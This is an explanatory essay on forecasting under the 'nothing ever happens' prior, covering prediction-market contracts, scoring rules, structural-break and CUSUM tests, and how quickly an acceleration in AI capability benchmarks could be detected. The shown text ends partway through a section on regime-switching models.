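# When the "nothing ever happens" prior fails: forecasting jumps in AI capability

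## The "nothing ever happens" rule and why it usually works

A forecaster estimating the probability of an election result, a war or a new technology can start by assuming that things will stay as they are, and move away from that assumption only when specific evidence points to a change. This starting assumption is an *inertia prior*, which internet users call "nothing ever happens". The rule does well on most questions but fails when the process behind the events changes. In artificial intelligence (AI), the hard part is recognising in time whether the process has changed. Forecasters miss the jump if they keep the rule too long, but dropping it at every announcement makes them less accurate on all the questions where no jump follows.

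*Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, written in 2012 by a competitor in the Good Judgment Project, states the rule as "favor the status quo" and puts it first among the tools a novice needs. The project was a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events, run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock with money from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The competitor had learned the rule from a blog post by a fellow participant, Paul Hewitt. One question in the first season was whether Marine Le Pen would cease to be a candidate for the French presidency before 10 April 2012. The competitor began with a low probability, since people who launch a presidential bid seldom abandon it before the contest starts, and then looked for evidence of a change. Le Pen's party regularly reported trouble collecting the endorsements that a candidate needs, but this had kept its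 candidate out of the race only once, in 1981, so it justified a small adjustment.

### The phrase and the Polymarket contract

Know Your Meme's *Nothing Ever Happens* traces the phrase to /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where users were writing it by July 2014, at first mostly out of boredom. It became a stock reply to any predicted upheaval. By 2024 it had an offshoot, described in Know Your Meme's *All In on Nothing Happens*, in which cartoon characters bet everything they have on a quiet outcome. In April 2021 one user posted a list of events that had supposedly changed nothing, including the Covid-19 pandemic. If a pandemic does not count as something happening, no event could count against the rule, so it is no longer a forecast.

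A market contract has to be more exact. Polymarket is a prediction market: traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 82 cents implies a probability of about 82%. The contract on Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) page opened on 6 January 2026 and pays "Yes" if none of thirteen conditions comes true by the end of the year:

- Donald Trump ceases to be US president.
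- Xi Jinping loses power in China.
- China invades Taiwan.
- The United States invades Iran.
- The Iranian regime falls.
- Russia invades a NATO country.
- Trump acquires Greenland.
- Republicans hold the presidency and both houses of Congress, with a supermajority in the Senate.
- Bitcoin reaches $1 million or falls to $10,000.
- Jeffrey Epstein turns out to be alive.
- An earthquake reaches magnitude 9.0.
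- A volcano erupts at 6 or more on the explosivity index.
- A meteor strikes with a force of at least 250 kilotons.

By 3 March the Iran war was in its fourth day, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) described traders arguing over whether Iran's supreme leader had been "out" by 28 February. They had bet more than $115 million on the question. About ten days later, PolyPulse's *Nothing Ever Happens* page showed the annual contract at 49.5%. The price recovered to 66% by mid-May, according to the Korean edition of Polymarket's contract page, *아무 일도 일어나지 않는다*, and stood at 82% in late August. American aircraft had bombed Iran, but airstrikes are not an invasion, and although the country's leader was dead, the regime had not fallen.

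Contracts with looser conditions gave different results in the same months. A sister contract on Accrue's *Nothing Ever Happens* page listed "US strikes Iran" by 31 March, which the war would satisfy on its first day. A February edition covered American or Israeli strikes on Iran, a ten-day government shutdown, a Bitcoin price of $60,000 and several other events that could easily happen. Trades listed on Struct's *Nothing Ever Happens* page priced "Something" at 99.9 cents. So the probability that "nothing happens" depends heavily on who wrote the list, and sometimes on when they defined its terms. Adler (2026), in *Let Me Get This Strait*, complained that Polymarket opened a contract in January on whether Iran would "severely restrict" shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, but defined the term only on 1 March, after the bombing had begun. The definition was a fall of at least 80% in a seven-day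 average of ship transits.

The chance that nothing on a list happens also falls as the list gets longer. If each of thirteen independent events has a 5% chance, the chance that none occurs is 0.95 to the thirteenth power, or 51%. A forecaster can therefore be right to bet against each event even though there is about an even chance that at least one will happen.

### Level, trend and event

"Things will stay as they are" can mean that a level persists, that a trend persists, or that a named event does not occur. These are different inertia priors, and they can lead to opposite forecasts on the same question.

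Let *y* be the latest value of some series, *g* its recent change per period, and *h* the number of periods until the deadline. A *no-change forecast* is *y*, and a *trend-continuation forecast* is *y* + *hg*. They differ by *hg*, so the choice between them matters more when the series is changing quickly or the deadline is far away. A forecaster using a prior against a named event instead takes the rate *p* at which such events have occurred per period and computes 1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*, the probability of at least one by the deadline.

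The conflict appears in a question from the tournament's second season about whether the United Nations count of registered Syrian refugees would exceed 250,000 before 1 April 2013. The count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day. With round numbers of 200,000 refugees and 1,500 new registrations a day, the no-change forecast never reaches the threshold, while the trend-continuation forecast passes it in 34 days. Several of the competitor's team-mates gave a 75% chance that the count would pass 250,000, and some were still at 85% or 91% when that was almost certain. It did so six months before the deadline. The flow of people was steady, and the count would have stayed below the threshold only if that flow had stopped.

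For a series with no clear direction, the level is the better guide. The same competitor forecast the monthly change in the United Nations food price index, and found that it had moved by 3% or more in only four months since August 2011. That put the chance of a smaller move, or none, at about two thirds. The competitor then shifted ten percentage points of probability from the falling outcomes to the rising ones because of reports of an American drought. The index rose by less than 3%, the outcome the competitor had rated most likely, at 35%.

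Tetlock's earlier study, which people cite as evidence for inertia, supports the claim that change tends to continue at its recent pace. The study collected 82,000 predictions from 284 political experts, who barely beat chance and did worse than simple statistical models. Zucker notes in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"* that those models extrapolated recent trends. For a fast-moving series, that method forecasts a lot of change.

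### Why the rule works

People write forecasting questions about possibilities that are in the news. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* connects this with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind. For example, someone opens a market on whether the United States will acquire Greenland because a president has been talking about it, and the talk raises traders' estimates more than it raises the actual probability.

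Short deadlines are also a large part of why the rule works. An event with a 10% chance over a year has a chance of about 0.9% in any one month, if the risk is spread evenly. Prices are also lower for earlier deadlines. In June 2026, Struct displayed a 5% chance of a permanent peace deal between the United States and Iran by 15 June and an 18% chance by 30 June. Most large changes also need several steps to succeed in order. If a deal needs an offer, an acceptance, agreed terms and a ratification, and each has a 70% chance once the previous step is complete, the deal has a 24% chance overall. People overestimate the overall chance, perhaps because each step looks likely.

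Bettors seem to overrate unlikely outcomes. Blockworks' *Why investors should say 'no' more often* cites research on horse racing in which bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, against 23% for bets placed at random. It also reports that one Polymarket trader made about $2.1 million by betting "no" on nearly everything. Other traders there were paying prices that implied a 13% chance that Jesus would return before the release of a video game.

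According to Polymarket's accuracy page, 73.3% of its resolved markets ended in "No". Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* reports that Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, turned that statistic into a trading program in April 2026. The program, named Nothing Ever Happens, buys only "No", and it loses money. A Hacker News commenter explained to Crispin that even if 99% of markets resolved "No", buying "No" in every market would earn nothing if prices already reflected that rate. A "No" that pays out 73.3% of the time is worth 73.3 cents. The single trader's $2.1 million shows that some prices were wrong, but a trader who doesn't know which ones can lose money, as the bot did.

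The 73% figure is also only a rough measure of how often the status quo holds. An election with ten candidates, listed as ten separate yes-or-no markets, produces nine "No" results even if the government changes hands. Conversely, Polymarket's own contract on nothing happening resolves "Yes" when the status quo holds.

The rule looks weakest on military questions. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), examined longshot trades, meaning purchases at 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these trades backed the winning outcome, compared with 25% in political markets and 52% on military and defence topics. The successful military and defence bets included a cluster in the last twelve hours before a market closed. Some of those buyers may have known what was coming. If so, the 52% figure reflects who was trading more than how often wars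 surprise people, but it still shows that a low price doesn't prove an event is unlikely. The Good Judgment Project asked whether a government force would take the Somali town of Kismayo before 1 November 2012, and the competitor who recommended the status quo listed that question as a counter-example.

### Scoring a forecaster who always says no

Whether the rule works depends on how one scores forecasts. The *base rate* is the share of similar past questions on which the event occurred. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events given a probability of 20% occur about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* tests calibration on 7,661 resolved markets. A commenter there pointed out that, for rare events, an analyst who groups all forecasts between 0% and 10% and expects 5% of the events to occur will misjudge a forecaster whose answers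 in that group were mostly 1%. The analyst should instead compare the share of events that occurred with the average forecast in the group.

Calibration alone is not enough, since a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the base rate. Scoring rules give each forecast a number. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, so lower is better. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for "Yes" and "No", which doubles every score.) The *log score*, in the form where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

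Suppose 5 of 100 questions resolve "Yes". A forecaster who says 5% every time has an error of 0.95 on five questions and 0.05 on the other ninety-five, so the mean Brier score is (5 × 0.9025 + 95 × 0.0025) / 100 = 0.0475. A forecaster who says 0% every time has an error of 1 on five questions and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.05.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% on every question | 0.0500 | infinite |
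| 1% on every question | 0.0491 | 0.240 |
| 5% on every question | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 30% on every question | 0.1100 | 0.399 |
| 50% on ten questions that include all five "Yes" cases, 0% on the rest | 0.0250 | 0.069 |

Under the Brier score, declaring rare events impossible worsens the score by 0.0025, which is too little to notice amid the noise of most tournaments. Giving them a 30% chance more than doubles the score. A competitor who cares only about rank therefore has little reason to think about rare events. The tournament competitor made the same point in the comments under the 2012 essay, noting that forecasts of 99% and 100% get about the same Brier score when they turn out wrong. Under the log score, however, a single "Yes" after a forecast of 0% permanently ruins a forecaster's record, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

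The last row shows the result worth aiming for. That forecaster cannot say which five events will occur but can narrow them down to ten, which halves the Brier score. Someone who never read the questions could earn a mean score of 0.05, even though it sounds excellent on its own. Asterisk (2026) faces the same problem in its analysis of prediction markets and declines to rank platforms by raw accuracy because their questions differ in difficulty.

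### Two criticisms, and what the rule's defenders can answer

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described the person in the table's top row in his essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022). A security guard at a shop that nobody wants to rob sometimes hears a noise. It is always the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but so would be a rock with "it's nothing" painted on it. Alexander argues that the guard's record hides the fact that he contributes no information, while his employer pays him for the one night in a thousand when the noise is a robber. He also worries that someone who already thinks a disaster unlikely will grow more confident after hearing several experts dismiss it. If every one of those experts was only repeating the base rate, the extra confidence is unjustified.

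A defender of the rule can accept nearly all of this. The guard's mistake is to round 0.1% down to zero and skip a check that takes a minute. A rock with "0.1%" painted on it would have perfect calibration and a finite log score. If burglars sound different from the wind, a guard who listens can do better than the rock and move towards the table's last row. If they don't, the rock is the best forecaster available, and a guard who raises the alarm at each noise to prove his worth is the 30% forecaster.

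Zucker grants that "nothing ever happens" is a reasonable default on most days, but thinks it fails for events with no close precedent, because people then wait for proof. His main example is Covid. On 31 January 2020 the news site Vox tweeted that the outbreak would not become a deadly pandemic. A week later a Vox reporter, Kelsey Piper, published an article that stressed how much was still unknown. She had already told her family to plan for quarantine, and she later said that she had softened her public writing to avoid sounding alarmist. Zucker attributes this to incentives, because a person who raises a false alarm loses credibility at once, while the harm from a missed catastrophe comes later and falls on everyone. He repeats a point from an earlier essay by Alexander, that nobody sensible would tell the public to relax if an asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth.

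The asteroid example is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. If the chance of impact is 10%, it is correct both to say that the asteroid will probably miss and to build shelters. Predicting that nothing will happen does harm when people treat the prediction as a reason not to prepare, and Zucker argues persuasively that they often do. His remedy is less convincing. He recommends prediction markets because traders can make money by taking unlikely events seriously. Yet in December 2021, Asterisk reports, traders on the Kalshi exchange gave a 3% chance that German Covid cases would pass 35,000 in a coming week. The Omicron variant arrived and the market resolved "Yes". Kalshi's Covid markets averaged only $8,000 in trades, so this was a weak test of whether financial incentives improve forecasts, but the traders missed on the kind of question for which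 Zucker recommends markets.

AI is his example of a future without precedent. He cites forecasters on Metaculus, a site where people compete without staking money, who give only a 10% chance that by 2050 AI will have fizzled, with no more impact than nuclear power. They give the other 90% to outcomes in which AI transforms the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for better or worse. Spread evenly over 24 years, a 90% chance comes to about 9% a year and less than 1% a month, so someone who believes these forecasts should still expect most questions about next month to resolve in favour of the status quo.

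That answer's weak point is its assumption that the risk is spread evenly. If long quiet stretches alternate with short periods of great change, the monthly figure is too high for most months and far too low for a few. Zucker would say that AI has entered one of those periods of change. People who raised earlier alarms also thought their cases were unprecedented, and most of them were wrong. Neither Zucker nor Alexander offers a way to tell in advance which claim of novelty to believe. Statisticians have no such method either, but once enough new data have come in, they can test a numerical series for a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data.

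## How to test whether a trend has broken

To test for a structural break, a statistician fits a series twice, once with a single trend line and once with a line that changes at some date. The line that changes always fits at least as well because it has more coefficients, so the statistician has to judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

### A trend line with a break

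Let *y* be the value of a series in period *t*, and let *e* be random noise. Up to a break at date *T*, the series follows

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *e*

and after *T* it follows

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* + *c*(*t* − *T*) + *e*.

The intercept *a* and slope *b* describe the old trend, *d* is a one-off jump, and *c* is the change in slope. If *d* and *c* are both zero, there is no break. In a *level shift*, only *d* differs from zero, so the series jumps once and then grows by *b* per period as before. In a *slope change*, *c* differs from zero, and the series grows by *b* + *c* per period from then on, with or without a jump at the start. Both changes are permanent, whereas a regime-switching model allows the series to return to its earlier pace.

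A level shift and a slope change lead to very different forecasts, but they look alike at first. Suppose the noise in a monthly series has a standard deviation of 1 point. Without noise, a level shift of 2 points would put each of the next three observations 2 points above the old trend, while a slope change of 1 point a month would put them 1, 2 and 3 points above it, also an average of 2. A statistician who knew the date and size of both possible breaks, and thought them equally likely, would still pick the wrong one 24% of the time after three months. After six months the error rate would be 0.3%, and after twelve the series would be about 2 points above the old trend if the level had shifted and about 12 if the slope had changed. Real analysts also have to estimate the date, the size and the noise, so they need longer.

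### Testing a date fixed in advance

The economist Gregory Chow worked out the case in which the analyst already knows when the break would have happened. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, showed how to test whether new observations belong to the same regression as the old ones. The analyst fits one line to all *n* observations and adds up the squared errors, which gives *S*₀. Next come two separate lines, one for each side of the date, whose squared errors add up to *S*₁. If each line has *k* coefficients, the test statistic is

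*F* = [(*S*₀ − *S*₁) / *k*] ÷ [*S*₁ / (*n* − 2*k*)].

The first bracket is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the second is an estimate of the noise. Without a break, *F* should be close to 1. A value far above 1 is evidence that the two sides follow different lines.

The scores below are invented. They follow a trend that gains two points a month for six months, then four points a month, plus noise of about two points.

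| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 23 | 22 | 28 | 26 | 31 | 32 | 36 | 41 | 42 | 50 | 50 | 57 |

A single line through all twelve months has a slope of 3.1 and squared errors that sum to 63.7. Separate lines for months 1–6 and 7–12 have slopes of 2 and 4, and each has squared errors of 14, for a total of 28. With *k* = 2 and *n* = 12,

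*F* = [(63.7 − 28) / 2] ÷ [28 / 8] = 17.9 / 3.5 = 5.1.

If there were no break and the noise were normally distributed, *F* would exceed 4.46 5% of the time and reach 5.1 about 3.7% of the time. An analyst who had named month 6 beforehand could therefore report a break at the 5% level.

Chow's method also covers cases with too few new points to fit a second line. With a single new observation, the analyst checks whether it falls outside the old line's prediction interval. In the invented series, the line for months 1–6 predicts a score of 34 for month 7, with a 95% interval from about 27 to 41. The actual score of 36 is well inside that interval, and the scores for months 8 and 9 are inside theirs. Month 10's score of 50 is the first to fall outside, just above the upper limit of 49.8, after four months of growth at twice the old rate.

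### Searching for the date

Usually nobody knows the date in advance. The analyst can compute *F* for every possible date and keep the highest value, but the highest of many values will often be large by luck alone, so the threshold has to be higher. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives the thresholds on a scale that, in large samples, equals *k* times *F*. For two coefficients, the 5% threshold is 5.97 for a single date in the middle of the series, 11.72 for a search of the middle 70% of the data, and 12.80 for a search of the middle 90%. Dividing by two gives the thresholds for *F*, which are 5.86 for a search of the middle 70% and about 3.0 for one date fixed beforehand. The 2003 table corrects Andrews's table from ten years earlier, in which the thresholds for eight coefficients were too low, so a test with a stated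 false-positive rate of 5% had a true rate of 8.4%.

In the invented series the highest *F* is 5.2, for a break after month 3. A break after month 5 or month 6 gives 5.1. The highest *F* is below the 5% threshold even though the pace doubled, and the estimated break date is three months too early. Andrews's thresholds are also only a guide here. The economist Bruce Hansen notes in his lectures *Structural Breaks* (2012) that they assume explanatory variables whose behaviour is stable over time, which a time trend's is not.

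Analysts leave the two ends of the series out of the search for a break because a line fitted to a handful of points can match almost any noise. Hansen recommends leaving out the first and last 15%, and points out that the search has little power to find breaks there. This is awkward for forecasters, who care most about whether the trend has changed recently. In a five-year series, the rule excludes the most recent nine months.

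### Several breaks and the Bayesian information criterion

A long series may break more than once, and trying every combination of dates becomes slow because the number of combinations grows with each extra break. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a faster method, which *Testing and Dating of Structural Changes in Practice*, by Zeileis, Kleiber and colleagues, explains and provides as free software. The program first computes the squared errors of the best line for every possible stretch of the data. If the last break falls at a given date, the earlier breaks must be the best ones for the data up to that date, so the program can build the best two-break solution from the best one-break solutions, the best three-break solution from the best two-break solutions, and so on. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of observations, however many breaks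 there are.

More breaks always reduce the squared errors, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. A common one is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which penalises extra coefficients:

BIC = *n* ln(*S* / *n*) + *q* ln *n*.

*S* is the sum of squared errors and *q* is the total number of coefficients and break dates. The analyst chooses the number of breaks that gives the lowest BIC. For the invented series, the BIC is 25.0 with no break and 22.4 with one, so the analyst would report a break that the search with Andrews's threshold did not confirm.

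Tests can also find breaks when the BIC favours none. Zeileis and colleagues studied the number of car drivers killed or seriously injured in Britain each month from 1969 to 1984. Their tests pointed to breaks in October 1973, when petrol rationing and lower speed limits came in, and in January 1983, when seat belts became compulsory. The BIC, however, was lowest with no breaks. They suspected that it performs badly when the regression includes past values of the series, as theirs did, and kept both breaks because the test statistics had two clear peaks. They may well have been right, but they had to use judgment to choose the number of breaks in this hard case.

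The Bai–Perron method is also poorly suited to the kind of break that matters most for AI, in which the trend's slope changes but the line stays connected. It estimates each stretch separately, so the line can jump at every break, and the software company Estima warns that the method cannot handle such a trend. If AI progress sped up without a sudden jump, an analyst would do better to fit two line segments that meet at the break.

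### Watching for a break as data arrive

These tests are for a fixed set of past data. A forecaster who wants to notice a break soon after it happens might repeat one every month. If each monthly test had a 5% false-positive rate and used only new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46%. In practice the tests share data, so the chance grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that an analyst who keeps repeating such a test will, with probability one, eventually find a break that does not exist.

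One remedy from Chu and colleagues is the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*. Each period, the forecaster predicts the next value from the old trend, divides the forecast error by its usual size, and adds the result to a running total. Under the old trend, positive and negative errors largely cancel, but after an upward break they are mostly positive and the total rises. The forecaster raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary, which Chu and colleagues set so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at a chosen level.

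Factories use a simpler version to monitor production. If *z* is the latest standardised error, the new total is

*C* = max(0, previous *C* + *z* − *m*),

and an alarm sounds when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. Subtracting the margin *m* each time stops small errors from adding up, and the total never falls below zero. In a set of university lectures, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best margin as half the size of the shift one wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, *m* is therefore 0.5.

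In the invented series, suppose the forecaster knows the old trend and that the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores for months 7 to 10 exceed the trend by 2, 5, 4 and 10 points, or 1, 2.5, 2 and 5 standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 from each of these deviations before adding it to the running total gives totals of 0.5, 2.5, 4.0 and 8.5. With a threshold of 3 the alarm comes in month 9, and with a threshold of 5 it comes in month 10.

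A lower threshold shortens the *detection delay*, the time between a break and when there is enough data to identify it with a chosen confidence, but produces more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for a CUSUM that tests only for upward shifts, with a margin of 0.5 and independent, normally distributed noise.

| Threshold *h* | Observations before a false alarm | Observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
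|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

With monthly data, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once in 78 years and a delay of ten months. A threshold of 3 shortens the delay to six months but gives a false alarm about once in ten years. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that starting the total partway to the threshold cuts the ten-month delay to 6.35 months, though false alarms become slightly more common. This helps only if the break comes soon after monitoring begins, before the total has fallen back toward zero.

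Changing the threshold can't remove the trade-off between false alarms and delay, but better data can, because the delay depends on how large the change is compared with the noise, as Chu and colleagues found in simulations. The delay also depends on when the break comes.

### How soon a doubled pace of AI progress would show

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the detection delay for AI. The team came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. The researchers needed a long series first, because most *benchmarks*, the standard tests of AI models, become too easy within months or a few years. They combined many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

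score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, a computer can estimate every *C* and *D* together and put all the models on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

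To test whether the scale would reveal a sudden acceleration, the team simulated one. In their example settings, 600 simulated models came out at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Capability grew linearly until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while the difficulty of 30 simulated benchmarks kept rising at the original pace. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers dropped scores below 5% or above 95%, which carry little information, and estimated capabilities from the rest. They then fitted a line with one bend, mainly to the frontier models, and estimated the date of the bend from the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio.

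The procedure found the doubling about three months after it began. With the example settings, capability normally rises by 0.35 units a year, so three months at double pace add about 0.09 units more than the usual trend would. That is less than twice the noise of 0.05 in a single model's capability, so detecting the change this early requires many models. The simulation supplies about fifteen new ones every three months.

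Noise had the largest effect on how long it took to detect an acceleration. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a quadrupled pace was only slightly quicker to detect than a doubled one.

False alarms weaken the result considerably. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and length of the data. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm raises that chance only to 23%, even if the procedure never misses a real doubling. The three-month figure is therefore best treated as the time to start looking for other evidence, which is also how the researchers recommend using it. They call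 the method ad hoc and suggest borrowing from the literature on sequential testing, which includes CUSUM. One likely fault is that the procedure compares two estimated slopes without allowing for the uncertainty in each. When the team applied it to real models, it placed a bend in spring 2024.

### How break tests mislead

Tests for a break give too many false positives in small samples. Hansen searched for a break in a forecasting equation for US economic output, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Using Andrews's thresholds, he got a *p*-value of 0.008, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no break. He then simulated many series with similar noise but no break, ran the same search on each, and counted how often the test statistic was higher than in the real data. The *p*-value rose to 0.106, which is not significant. His series covered about 200 quarters,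 while Ho and colleagues had 179 AI models, only a fraction of which set a new record when they came out.

Estimated break dates can be even vaguer. Hansen's best estimate for the break in output was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% confidence interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which leaves out the best estimate.

Analysts can also search for a date without realising it. Someone who sees a chart bend upwards in one month and then runs a Chow test on that month has already searched the others by eye, and should use the higher threshold. Testing many series also makes a false positive more likely. If an analyst runs independent tests on twenty benchmarks, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows a break where none exists.

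A plausible event near the estimated date of a break proves little, because one can nearly always be found. Zeileis and colleagues found that the Nile's yearly flow at Aswan fell by about 23% after 1898. They called the first Aswan dam the obvious reason, but the dam did not open until 1902.

Release schedules alone can create a break in the trend for AI models. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month and the company releases it every six months. The best public model is then three months behind on average. If the company switches to monthly releases, the average lag drops to half a month, and the public series gains 2.5 points even though research is no faster. During the switch, this level shift could look like a slope change. A long wait followed by several releases in quick succession has a similar effect.

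Scores on a single benchmark can speed up and then slow down even when capability grows steadily. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, if *α* is 1, the difficulty is 4, and capability rises from zero by one unit a year, the yearly scores are 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A test would show an acceleration over the first five years and a slowdown over the last four. Combining benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models yet do well.

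The noise may also persist from one model to the next. If developers build each model on the previous one, a lucky success raises every later score, and the series can drift away from its trend for years without any change in the underlying process. An ordinary break test mistakes this drift for a break. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests that distinguish such drift from a broken trend among the field's three main innovations of the previous fifteen years.

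### Placebo dates and the launch of ChatGPT

A simple safeguard is to run the same test on dates when nothing special happened. Rafe and Das (2026) did this in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, using monthly counts of US patent documents in eight fields of AI and an index of Google searches for twenty AI-related terms. For each month of 2022, they took the twelve months before and the twelve months after, and compared a single model of the whole period with separate models of the two halves, much as Chow's test does. Four of the months contained a milestone: the image generators DALL-E 2 (April) and Stable Diffusion (August), the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October), and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT (November). The other eight served as placebos.

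February, a placebo month, came first with a score of 0.358. ChatGPT's month came eleventh of the twelve, with −3.711. A negative score means that splitting the data made the overall fit worse. The milestone months averaged −2.09, barely higher than the placebos' −2.26. Rafe and Das write that no milestone was among the top three, but DALL-E 2 is second in their table, with 0.130. An analyst who had tested only that month would have seen a positive score and might have announced that DALL-E 2 had changed the course of AI, even though an uneventful month scored higher.

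We can infer little from the result about whether ChatGPT itself marked a break, and nothing about AI capability, which the study did not measure. US patent applications normally become public about eighteen months after filing, so hardly any of those published in the year after ChatGPT's launch could have been a response to it. The search index tracked general interest in AI, and the later surge in searches about generative AI appeared mostly in a separate component that the main analysis left out. Rafe and Das also report that the estimated links between patents and searches changed most around ChatGPT's launch, although that measure did not count towards the score.

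Even if ChatGPT's month had ranked first, the result would not have been significant at the 5% level, because with only twelve candidate months, each has an 8.3% chance of ranking first by luck. Reaching the 5% level would take at least nineteen placebo months in addition to ChatGPT's.

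## How to forecast when the pace can switch

A forecaster has to give a number for the next period even while a break test is inconclusive. If the old trend has ended, a forecast based on it will be wrong, and later ones will probably be wrong in the same direction.

### Why a well-fitted model keeps missing

Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, ask why economic forecasts sometimes do far worse than a model's past record would suggest. They list seven sources of error, including missing variables, badly estimated coefficients, faulty data and noise. Most of these usually make forecasts less precise without making them consistently too high or too low. Consistent misses come mainly from unanticipated location shifts, which they call "the key culprit". A location shift is a change in the average around which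 a process moves or in its rate of growth. A change in the slope of an AI capability index is a location shift in the points the index gains each half-year.

Suppose a series has always hovered around 10 and closes half of any gap to that average in each period. A forecaster has a model that describes this behaviour exactly. The average then rises to 14, and the forecaster doesn't know. Leaving out noise, the next four periods look like this:

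| Period | Actual value | Model's forecast | Model's error | No-change forecast | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 2 | 13 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 13.75 | 11.75 | 2 | 13.5 | 0.25 |

The model's forecasts are always 2 points too low because they point back towards 10 while the series climbs towards 14. The error equals the size of the shift times the share of the gap that closes each period (4 × 0.5), and it lasts until someone changes the model. The no-change forecast is also 2 points too low at first, but its error then halves each period. It does well because the latest value already reflects the new average and every influence the modeller left out, and because the forecast has no coefficients to estimate.

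*Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (Clements and Hendry, 1996) describes a British example. An economist had estimated models of wages, prices and unemployment on data up to mid-1979, when Margaret Thatcher came to power, and used them to forecast the 1980s. The models that included the long-run relationship between the three variables failed badly. A model that used only changes in the variables did well, although it left out information that had been valid until then.

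Removing the old average in this way is called *differencing*. For a series without a trend, the simplest version forecasts no change from the latest value. For a growing series, it forecasts that the latest change will repeat. Neither can foresee a break, so if the shift comes after the forecast is made, the simple forecast is as biased as the model's. Clements and Hendry say that such a device tracks outcomes after the event rather than really forecasting them. Just after a break, inertia therefore helps if it means staying with the latest data, but does harm if it means expecting a return to the old normal.

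### The cost of reacting quickly

A forecaster can also keep the model and add its latest error to the next forecast, which is called an *intercept correction*. In the table, the model's error in period 1 is 2, so the corrected forecast for period 2 is 11 + 2 = 13, which is exactly right. Clements and Hendry show that the correction removes the bias completely if the constant term shifted only once, before the forecast.

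With real data, however, the latest error also contains noise, which the correction carries into the next forecast. If the shift causes a bias *b* and the noise has variance *σ*², the next forecast's mean squared error is *b*² + *σ*² without the correction and 2*σ*² with it. The correction reduces this error only if the bias is larger than the noise's standard deviation, and it doubles the error if nothing has shifted. Averaging several recent errors reduces the noise but makes the forecast slower to adjust to a shift.

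A forecaster who can put a probability on the break can correct part of the way, instead of correcting fully as if the break were certain or not at all as if it were impossible.

### Hamilton's two regimes

In *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989), the economist James Hamilton showed how to calculate that probability. He modelled postwar US output as switching between a state of positive growth and a state of negative growth. The state isn't directly observable, so the analyst infers it from the growth figures. Hamilton estimated that a typical recession permanently lowered output by 3%.

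The model has an average for each state, a noise level, and *transition probabilities*, which are the chances of moving from one state to another in each period. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2014) gives US expansions an annual growth rate of 4.5% and a 95% chance each quarter of continuing into the next, so they last twenty quarters on average.

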